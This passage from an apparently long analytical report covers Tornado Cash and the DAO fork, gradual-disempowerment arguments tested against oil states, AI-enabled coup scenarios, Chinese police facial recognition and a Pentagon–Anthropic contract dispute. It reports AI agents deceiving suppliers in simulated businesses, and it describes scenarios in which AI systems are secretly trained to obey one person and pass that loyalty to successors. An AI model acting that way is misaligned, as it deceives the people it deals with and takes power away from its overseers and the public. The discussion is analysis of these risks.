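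That may overstate the danger to the pools. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a transaction waits two minutes on average if one block in ten comes from a willing builder, and 20 minutes if only one in a hundred does. The pools stop only if every builder refuses and nobody else is willing to make a block, and they would start working again as soon as somebody changed their mind. Tornado Cash can run with any one willing participant, whereas the Trelleborg benefits office relied on its last three caseworkers.

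It is unclear why some participants kept including Tornado Cash transactions in blocks. Those blocks earned lower fees on average, so Brownworth and colleagues rule out money as the motive and attribute the choice to philosophical reasons. But the figures would look the same if builders were indifferent, because filtering transactions out takes effort. Nobody running a node appears to have tried to reject the blocks.

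Tornado Cash's need for a crowd of users hurt it much more. One willing builder is enough to process a withdrawal, but users need many other depositors to get much privacy. Cristodaro and colleagues found that use also collapsed on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, despite their weaker ties to the United States. They suggest that shared software spread the effect, since major wallets use the same compliance tools on all three. OFAC drove most people away by making Tornado Cash inconvenient and legally risky, without having to disable the code.

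### Whether ownerless software can be property

Six users sued the Treasury, arguing that it had exceeded its powers. The law allowed the government to block property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury won in August 2023, but an appeals court reversed that decision on 26 November 2024. Judge Willett reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that owners can normally exclude other people from it. Nobody could exclude anyone from the pools, so he concluded that they were not property.

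The Treasury also argued that its own definition of property covered contracts and services. Willett replied that a contract needs at least two parties and that a pool has nobody on the other side. He said the pools were tools for providing a service, not services. The lower court had compared them to a vending machine. Willett objected that the owner of a vending machine can unplug it, whereas the developers of Tornado Cash could not stop North Korea from using the pools.

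The opinion overstates the pools' independence. It states that smart contracts do not require validators, the people who add and check blocks, but the behaviour of the builders shows that a deposit or withdrawal does not take effect until somebody puts it in a block. This mistake doesn't undermine the ruling, because processing a pool's transactions does not make anyone its owner. But the opinion leaves out the people through whom a government could still act.

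On 21 March 2025 OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its blacklist. The Treasury cited "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. The appeals ruling covered only contracts that nobody can change, and Willett noted that Congress could update the law.

The ruling gives developers a reason to give up the power to change their contracts. The government may be able to sanction a contract as property if its developers keep that power, but it can't do so under the same law if they give it up. But Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation requiring that people be able to upgrade or amend the contracts a DAO uses. Developers who comply may expose those contracts to sanctions.

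### Prosecuting the developers

Governments could still punish the people who wrote the software. Dutch authorities arrested Pertsev in August 2022, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024) notes that he kept developing the tool until his arrest, two years after the pools became permanent. Lawyers were still discussing his appeal at a conference in 2026, according to *Can Code Commit a Crime?* by the DeFi Education Fund, a group that campaigns for such developers.

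The United States charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Greenbacker, Hutchison and colleagues explain in *A Whirlwind of Change* (2025) that neither the appeals ruling nor the delisting directly affected the prosecutions, and that one of the founders remained under sanctions.

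The developers were still legally responsible for what they had done after they lost control of the pools. Prosecution may deter others from building something similar, but it cannot change existing contracts, so Pertsev could not shut down the pools even if a judge ordered him to.

### How Ethereum's users overruled a contract

Ethereum's users had already shown in 2016 that they could override a smart contract. That spring, a project called The DAO raised 11.5 million ETH, about 14% of all the ether at the time. It was an investment fund with more than 18,000 investors and no employees. The investors would vote on what to fund, and smart contracts would carry out their decisions.

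Because of a flaw in the code, when an investor withdrew money, the contract sent the ether before updating its record of what it owed. In June a thief used a program that repeatedly requested the same money before the update, and took about 3.6 million ETH. Another rule in the code stopped the thief from spending it for about four weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate what to do.

Nobody could repair the contract from inside, so in July Ethereum's developers released a new version of the software that nodes run. It made a one-off exception to the normal rules and moved the fund's ether into a new contract where investors could collect their money. The developers could not force anyone to install it, but most users followed the new version, which in effect undid the theft.

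Some users refused because they believed nobody should rewrite the record, even to undo a theft. They carried on with the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the thief kept the ether. Everyone who had owned ether before the split then owned the same number of coins on each chain, and the value of each kind depended on who would accept it. Ethereum Classic was still running in November 2026, with 515 nodes, compared with about 8,600 for Ethereum in June 2023.

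In principle, Ethereum's users could do the same to Tornado Cash by adopting software that froze the pools or rejected every transaction involving them. A smart contract is permanent only as long as the people who run its blockchain leave it alone. No official controls this override, it has no fixed procedure, and people who disagree can keep using the old version of the blockchain. Australian welfare recipients who disagreed with Robodebt had no comparable way to opt out.

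The override is also very hard to use. In 2016 Ethereum was a year old, the theft was obvious and a large share of its users had money at stake. Most victims of North Korean hackers are not among the people who would have to agree to freeze Tornado Cash. Freezing the pools would also trap innocent depositors' money and could split Ethereum again, with far more money at risk than in 2016.

### What an AI that adapts would add

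The Tornado Cash contracts follow fixed rules and do not optimise for anything. When the websites went down, the contracts could not set up new ones, look for users or offer builders a better price. An AI agent might be able to do some of this. In the shops described earlier, agents found suppliers, advertised for staff and obtained permits, although they often needed rescuing.

This flexibility would make it riskier to give up control. Anyone could read the code of the pools before they became permanent and work out what it would do with any deposit. The code could contain a flaw, but it could not change later. Nobody can check an AI agent's future decisions in this way. In simulated businesses, agents whose task was to make money deceived their suppliers without being told to.

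An agent also costs money to run. A pool could sit unused for ten years and still return a deposit if Ethereum was still running, because the person withdrawing pays the fee. Large AI models need far more computing than Ethereum can supply, so an agent would have to run on ordinary servers, whose owner could switch it off or demand payment. To keep running without a sponsor, it would have to earn enough to cover those bills, but most of the businesses that agents have run so far have lost money. On this evidence, an AI agent would help Tornado Cash find users and get around obstacles, but the agent would be much easier to shut down than the pools.

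## Oil states and the argument that governments serve the people they need

A state that sells oil has an easy source of money, unlike an AI agent trying to pay its own bills. It can pay its officials and soldiers without collecting much tax, so it depends less on the people it governs. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as a warning of gradual disempowerment, the loss of influence they expect people to suffer once governments no longer need their work or taxes.

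### How people could lose influence without a coup

In this argument, people have two kinds of influence. They exercise explicit influence on purpose, by voting, campaigning or choosing what to buy. Implicit influence comes from being needed, and it gives some protection even to people who cannot vote. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and one that wants an army has a reason not to enrage soldiers' families.

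In this argument, AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more and more jobs. Firms and agencies that keep using people fall behind, so even managers who would rather keep their staff replace them. As wages shrink, the government comes to rely on taxing the companies that own or use AI. AI also takes over work inside the state, including some of the work of police and soldiers. A strike, a tax revolt or a mass resignation then does the government little harm.

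Votes become less powerful for the same reason. A government that ignored an election result used to risk strikes and mutinies. Without that risk, politicians gain more from pleasing whoever supplies the AI and the money.

These changes reinforce one another. People who earn less have less political influence, and a state that neglects them can let companies automate faster. Culture could also shift if AI produces most of what people read and watch, including arguments for more automation. All of this could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be global and permanent, and could even end in human extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well.

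### Why a ruler's coalition matters

Selectorate theory is a formal account of why rulers look after the people they need. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set it out in their 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. It assumes that leaders want above all to stay in power. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) defines the selectorate, *S*, as the residents who have a real say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader can't do without. In a democracy, *S* is roughly the electorate and *W* is the number of voters needed to win. In Saudi Arabia, the royal family has the say in who leads, according to a talk in Harvard Growth Lab's *#DevTalks*.

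Suppose a ruler has 100 units a year to share and the selectorate, *S*, is 200 people. Each supporter can receive 5 units if the ruler needs a coalition of 20, or 25 units if the ruler needs only 4. A rival may try to tempt supporters away, but once in power will pick a lasting coalition from the whole selectorate. A defector's chance of a place in it is *W*/*S*, which is 10% with a coalition of 20 and 2% with a coalition of 4. A defector can therefore expect 0.5 units a year in either case (10% of 5 or 2% of 25). A loyal member receives ten times that in the larger coalition and fifty times that in the smaller one.

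In practice the ruler can keep most of the 100 units. A rival can offer a defector a full share in the first year but can't credibly promise one after that, so the ruler only has to beat one good year followed by a gamble. Suppose members care only about these payments and value next year's at 90% of this year's. If *z* is the yearly payment to each member, the ruler needs

*z*/(1 − 0.9) ≥ 100/*W* + [0.9/(1 − 0.9)] × (*W*/*S*) × *z*

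The left side is the value of staying loyal permanently, and the right side is the rival's first-year offer plus the chance of a place in the coalition later. The table also includes a coalition of half the selectorate for comparison.

| Size of coalition | Each member's share of all 100 | Chance of a lasting place with a rival | Total the ruler has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50% | 18 |
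| 20 | 5 | 10% | 11 |
| 4 | 25 | 2% | 10 |

Shrinking the coalition from 20 supporters to 4 saves the ruler very little, but it has more effect on how the ruler spends money. Suppose a clinic costs 10 units and is worth 1 unit to each person who can use it. A coalition of 20 gets 20 units of benefit, so the clinic wins the ruler more support than 10 units in cash would. A coalition of 4 gets only 4 units, so the ruler hands out cash instead, and the other 196 members of the selectorate and everyone outside it go without a clinic.

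The evidence for the theory is disputed. The 2003 book reported that governments with larger coalitions spent more, even after controlling for how democratic the country was. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the method had not properly controlled for democracy. It included only the part of democracy that coalition size (*W*) and selectorate size (*S*) could not explain, so the estimate for *W* included any effect it shared with democracy. When democracy itself was included, the estimated effect of *W* on spending changed from 2.32 to −4.47, meaning that larger coalitions went with lower spending. Most of the book's other important findings did not hold either.

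In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and their colleagues accepted the criticism of the method and ran new tests. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 measures of public and private benefits. The question is hard to settle statistically because researchers estimate *W* from much the same data they use to measure democracy.

In a dictatorship, the coalition may include officers and officials whose work the ruler needs, so automating that work with AI makes the coalition smaller. In a democracy, however, the election rules determine *W*, and a candidate needs just as many votes after people lose their jobs. AI would shrink the coalition there only if somebody also changed the rules or stopped obeying them, which would be easier if fewer people were in a position to refuse to go along.

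### Income that doesn't depend on citizens

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also model what happens when a government has income from oil, minerals or foreign aid. They call these free resources, because the government can collect them without giving citizens the conditions they need to be productive. The government's budget is

*R* + *N* × *r* × *f*(*g*) ≥ *p* × *g* + *W* × *z*

*R* is the income from free resources. The rest of the left side is tax revenue, where *N* is the number of taxpayers, *r* is the tax rate and *f*(*g*) is what each person produces when the government provides an amount *g* of public goods. The right side consists of the cost of those goods, at price *p*, and the payments *z* to each member of the coalition.

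Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, raise tax revenue because informed people who can meet freely are more productive. They also help people organise a revolt, so a ruler who fears revolt has to choose between more revenue and more safety. Suppose that closing newspapers and banning meetings cuts tax revenue from 80 units to 50. A government with no other income loses more than a third of its budget, but one that also receives 400 units from oil loses only about 6%.

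Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found this pattern in their data. When revolution threatened, governments with free resources provided fewer public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian, while governments without them provided more public goods and democratised.

AI could have the same effect as a rise in *R*. While people produce most of a country's output, a government that neglects their health or education loses tax revenue. If machines produced that output, the government could neglect people and lose very little revenue.

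### Whether oil holds back democracy

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the link between oil and authoritarian rule in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian, even after he accounted for other differences between them. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not.

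Ross found tentative support for three explanations. Oil money lets governments keep taxes low and hand out favours, which weakens people's demands for a say in government. It pays for stronger security forces. It can also make a country rich without the social changes, such as better education and more specialised jobs, that usually lead people to demand democracy. Gradual Disempowerment relies mainly on the first two, because it concerns what a government can do when it doesn't need its people.

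Comparisons between countries can mislead, though. A badly governed country may depend on oil because nothing else in its economy has grown, in which case bad government causes the dependence. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many of their tests countries became more democratic.

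Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but found that oil had clearly hindered democracy since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments there gained control of it in the 1970s. If that is right, oil helps a government stay in power only when the government receives the profit.

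*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), by Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes, complicates this argument. They found that oil helps dictatorships survive mainly by protecting them from rival would-be dictators, and that it did not make a transition to democracy less likely. They also found that dictatorships with more oil income spend more on their armed forces, which may deter coups.

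These studies reach different conclusions about democracy, but the later ones find that oil money has helped authoritarian incumbents stay in power. That is good evidence for one part of the gradual disempowerment argument. There is much less evidence that oil destroys existing democracies, and people in most rich countries would want to know whether AI could destroy theirs.

### Norway and the Gulf states

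Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not harm. It had parliamentary government from 1884 and universal suffrage from 1913, long before companies struck oil in its part of the North Sea in 1969. The state took a large share of the profits and, since the 1990s, has saved much of the money in a fund that invests abroad. A budget guideline limits what governments spend from the fund to its expected real return, currently 3% a year. Norwegians still pay high taxes and vote governments out of office.

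The families that rule Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were already in power when the oil money arrived. None of the four countries taxes wages, yet their citizens get a lot from the state, including free schooling and healthcare and often a government job. So these rulers have not abandoned people whose taxes they don't need, but citizens have few ways to make them keep providing these benefits. Kuwait had the strongest elected parliament of the four until 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

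The Gulf also has millions of people whose work is essential but who have almost no influence. In Qatar and the Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. Both economies would collapse if they all left, but the authorities can deport any worker who causes trouble, and employers can recruit another. Being needed as a group gives people little power if each of them is easy to replace. The implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore depends on people being able to act together, and many workers could lose that influence well before AI can do their jobs.

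Norway offers some hope for countries that are already democracies when AI takes over much of the work. But the Norwegian government never stopped needing workers, taxpayers and conscripts, so we can't tell from its example whether voting alone is enough to keep a government serving its people.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Oil revenue can replace taxes, but an oil-rich ruler still needs clerks, engineers and soldiers, and has to keep them loyal. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI would not need most of them, so the example of the Gulf states may lead us to underestimate the risk that a government with AI would stop serving its people. The United Arab Emirates could soon have both oil money and AI agents doing much of the government's work.

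Oil and AI also differ in who owns them, since governments usually own the oil under their territory, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI systems. A government that depends on taxes from a few AI companies has to satisfy those companies, and their owners could end up in its winning coalition. This would limit the government's power but do little for anyone else. Ownership also matters in Andersen and Ross's explanation, in which oil became a problem for democracy once governments controlled the profits.

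AI can also help the people a government would rather ignore. Citizens can't do much with crude oil, but they can use AI to follow what officials are doing, write complaints and organise. The surge of AI-written claims that Schmitz and colleagues described is a small example, because it forced some agencies to respond.

Finally, oil states exist in a world that still runs mostly on human work. Their unhappy citizens can look for jobs abroad, and the countries that buy their oil need workers. If AI replaced labour everywhere, people could not move to a place that needed them. No country has ever been in that position, so we can't infer from oil states how governments would behave in it.

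### Who would be left in charge

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, agrees that governments could lose interest in citizens whose labour has no value. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that the more likely result is a small group of very powerful people, not everyone losing power. If AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it does what the people in charge of it want, its owners would stay in control.

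Davidson's economic argument is that income has to go to someone. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own shares and other assets, and AI could invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could keep adding systems until competition pushed those wages down to the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax whatever was left.

Davidson also finds it hard to see how the people at the top would lose power. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they would see the danger coming, and they are few enough to agree on how to stop it. Davidson guesses that a future in which researchers solve the technical problem of alignment but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

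Oil states fit Davidson's version better. The Gulf's ruling families did not lose power to their oil companies, but ordinary citizens ended up with little say. However, pumps and pipelines do not make decisions, so this is weak evidence about what happens to a ruler who delegates most decisions to AI.

Jan Kulveit replied that leaders often serve their institutions more than they control them. The British tax authority and its predecessors have collected revenue in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over the taxes and could spend the money, but the King today has hardly any say. Officials could similarly end up approving whatever a government's AI proposed. If the AI served a president personally, the country would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight that.

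Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. The English beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II, the American colonies won their independence by force, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings knew this history when they gave up their remaining powers. This is a good objection, and it also supports the idea that power comes from being needed, because these kings lost to people they had relied on for taxes and soldiers.

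Kulveit also doubts that owning assets would protect people, because property is only safe if the state enforces owners' rights. Davidson answered that everyone already relies on the state for this. Someone replying for Kulveit pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. The same person noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Anthropic went public in November 2026, but a person still needs savings to buy shares.

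To get round this, Davidson suggests that the government could tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest, and let them spend only the returns. This would be like splitting Norway's oil fund into personal accounts. It would spread the income widely, and the government would not have to approve the payments every year. But a later government could still take the money if the account owners had no way to resist.

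Another reply, by one of Kulveit's co-authors, is that leaders might knowingly accept a deal in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI is unconstrained after that. Once some leaders did this, others would have to follow or fall behind. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might not agree on how to share the gains. Truthful advisers may not help much, since political leaders already ignore good advice. Davidson concedes that companies might stop offering truthful AI because customers prefer flattery, but thinks this would probably not go far enough to hide a disaster.

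Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit's argument assumes AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He accepts that the argument would fail if AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. AI that obeys each owner can still produce a result that hardly anyone wants, just as two governments can each arm themselves sensibly and end up less safe.

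Davidson also thinks people can safely wait, because a gradual loss of influence would be easier to see and correct than a coup. Robodebt is a reason to doubt this, since it continued for more than two years after newspapers exposed its problems. A gradual loss of influence would be even harder to correct, because people would have less power to press for changes.

Davidson's version is not much better for most people. Whether a few owners or the AI systems themselves end up in charge, everyone else lives under a government that doesn't need them. The difference matters for prevention, because laws on ownership and competition may help against a small group of people but would do less if AI systems were escaping everyone's control.

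### Handing decisions to AI

Davidson's other main objection is that handing decisions to AI may be good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could be better in all three respects. Davidson thinks that not letting AI take over could be a grave mistake. Kulveit responds by asking whom the AI is aligned to, since a competent system that serves only the government gives citizens no more control than an incompetent one.

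In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began arguing about this in public. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The report also listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. A 2024 essay by Amodei describes a possible economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources. But he had also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if AI would decide better.

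People who favour handing some decisions to AI often compare it with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that nobody should be comfortable with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future", and neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

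Amodei replied on the day the Axios report came out. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will. He said that AI should answer to democratic processes and that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

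Mills reports that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed. Five days after the Axios report, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This proposal is more specific than a slogan but would be difficult to enforce.

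It is unclear how many people in the industry favour a handover. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, speaks of a "silent consensus" that AI will replace people as the main force in society. He says people share this view because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity but did not want it to. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people working on AI safety support a handover. Such estimates are unreliable if they count people who merely expect one. Williams also doubts Amodei's denial that he supports a handover, partly because other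 leaders at Anthropic have made more explicit statements.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear in extreme cases, but much government work involves both. Trelleborg's software can decide a benefit claim by itself, which is both a task and a small act of government. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a country could hand over its government one task at a time without anyone proposing to let AI rule. Executives who promise to keep people in control have the same problem, because each task may look harmless when a company automates it.

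The comparison with self-driving cars also overlooks that passengers still choose where to go and can vote to ban the cars. If AI decides who receives money or whom the police arrest, it affects people's ability to object later. Handing over such decisions is safer if somebody can take them back and has a reason to. Michigan, for example, still had staff who could take fraud decisions back from its software, and claimants were already suing the state.

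## Police and soldiers: China's facial recognition and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that wants to arrest its opponents or ignore an election result needs police officers and soldiers to carry out its orders, and some of them may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, because a leader could replace officers and soldiers with machines loyal to one person. No country has done that. But police forces in China have bought facial-recognition AI on a large scale, and in 2026 the US military and Anthropic went to court over who may limit what a state's AI does.

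### When soldiers refuse

Security forces can stop a coup by refusing orders, but refusal doesn't always work. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, so the Chinese army replaced him and cleared the city under other commanders. A leader can survive some refusals as long as enough people obey. In selectorate theory, those people belong to the winning coalition.

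Forethought points out that leaders have to earn and keep the loyalty of soldiers and officials, whereas a developer could train AI systems to obey one person no matter what. A head of state might demand this openly, insisting as commander-in-chief that military robots obey presidential orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army in a hurry trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, so in some situations the robots would carry out an illegal order.

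A coup could also happen in secret. The head of an AI company might tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to later ones, until some of them controlled military equipment. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack into an army's robots or plan a more traditional coup. After any of these coups, strikes would achieve little, and the new ruler could replace even the people who had helped.

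The argument assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025. The systems would have to beat top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and control robots that could fully replace soldiers. Forethought notes that many researchers and industry leaders thought this plausible within five or ten years. It estimates that by 2030 a company could run 1 billion to 10 billion such systems if they used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. Openly or secretly loyal AI is also dangerous in this way only if armies and governments use it. The argument doesn't assume that one company leads the field, that the country is already a dictatorship, or that researchers have solved alignment.

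The check could weaken long before machines replaced everyone. If each member of a secret plot has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of staying secret, while one that needs 10 has a 60% chance. In practice people influence one another, so a few refusals can lead to many more.

### How Chinese police forces respond to unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether local governments in China buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether it helps them prevent further unrest. They measured unrest using GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, which listed 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts for deals with 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI. Police forces and other public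 security agencies had signed 28,023 of these deals. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

Beraja and colleagues then compared each prefecture, an area between a county and a province in size, with itself over time. When a prefecture had 18 more events of unrest in a quarter, its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more AI contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. In standard deviations, a measure of how much figures typically vary, unrest rose by one and contracts by about 0.2. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

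Unrest and purchases could still have a common cause, such as a fast-growing local economy, so the researchers used the weather to predict unrest. A storm can keep protesters at home, or bring them out if the government handles the damage badly, but it gives the police no obvious direct reason to buy facial recognition. A statistical procedure selected the best predictors of local unrest from 18 weather measurements and combinations of them, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The researchers then measured how purchases responded to the predicted unrest.

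The estimated effect was larger this way, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But the method splits the data at random, and across 100 random splits the median estimate was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison. Weather alone did not predict purchases, which is mildly reassuring, though it did not predict unrest strongly either. The results are good evidence that unrest leads the police to buy AI, and 0.2 is a safer estimate of the effect than 0.38.

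### Whether the technology prevents unrest

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most unrest buy the most AI, and a direct comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather that usually leads to unrest, and found that it had less effect in places that already owned more police AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. AI and cameras together cut it by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

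This evidence is weaker than the evidence on purchases. In the simplest test, the result for AI alone is significant only at the 10% level, though it is significant at the usual 5% level once the researchers account for population. The researchers also did not assign AI to places at random, so a government that buys a lot of it may have become more repressive in other ways. Police hiring and the career ambitions of local leaders did not explain the result. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies bought had no significant effect on unrest, as the researchers expected, but the estimates are so imprecise that the difference between the two kinds of AI could be partly due to chance.

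The data end in 2020, but people could still threaten the government after that, despite very extensive surveillance. In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions broke out in Beijing, Shanghai and other cities full of cameras. Police later tracked down many of the participants, but the government also dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

### Fewer patrol officers, more desk officers

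A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring significantly fewer officers and putting more of their recruits into desk jobs instead of patrols. Beraja and colleagues report the size of these changes only in an appendix. They attribute the changes to AI doing some of the work of patrol officers, while the police still need skilled people to analyse what it produces. The average prefecture hired about 59 officers a year, so a fall in hiring would take a long time to shrink the force much.

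These changes fit both expectations about automation. Each remaining analyst may matter more to the police, while the government needs fewer officers overall. Nobody has measured whether the new desk officers are more obedient than the patrol officers they partly replace, but their job may give them fewer occasions to refuse. An officer facing a crowd can see who is in it and how an order will affect them, while an analyst does the small, routine task of matching a face to a name and leaves the arrest to other officers.

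Facial recognition could also reduce refusals by preventing the situations in which they happen. If the police identify organisers early enough to prevent a protest, nobody has to order soldiers to clear a square. A government could then become safer from its own army without replacing any soldiers, which Forethought's argument about robots doesn't cover.

### How unrest helped the AI companies

The purchases also benefited the companies that made the software. Beraja and colleagues treated a firm's first government contract as politically motivated if it came from a security agency in a place with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, firms with these contracts had each produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers and about a third for governments. The firms were also 3 to 4 percentage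 points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another kind of public body in a place with as much unrest.

If these findings are right, unrest leads the government to buy facial recognition software, the purchases pay for better software, and better software helps the government prevent unrest. The researchers call it "AI-tocracy" when this cycle keeps an authoritarian government in power and its AI industry growing. This cycle would not make the police self-perpetuating, because they would still need taxes, engineers and officers.

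Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. They inferred the political motive from the timing of the contracts, and they counted new products rather than major advances. Because they studied only facial recognition, they could not tell whether it drew money and talent away from other kinds of AI.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

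Chinese companies sold the police what they wanted, but in the United States, Anthropic tried to keep some limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses".

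Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but wanted the contract to keep ruling out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to use lethal force by itself, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.

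On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Formal designations under two laws followed in early March. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. The next day, a senior official was still exchanging draft contracts with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here".

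### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because the laws behind them send disputes to different courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had first argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that once the military had a model, the company could not reach it, change it, shut it down or see what the military asked it to do. The government then argued that it could not trust the company. Lin set aside the designation before her and issued a permanent injunction, according to Techdirt, though she accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers.

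On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The majority concluded that the department could not be sure Claude would work as needed.

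| | California, August 2026 | Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
| Main fact about Claude | Anthropic cannot interfere with a model the military is using | Anthropic's training makes Claude refuse some tasks |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
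| Outcome | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

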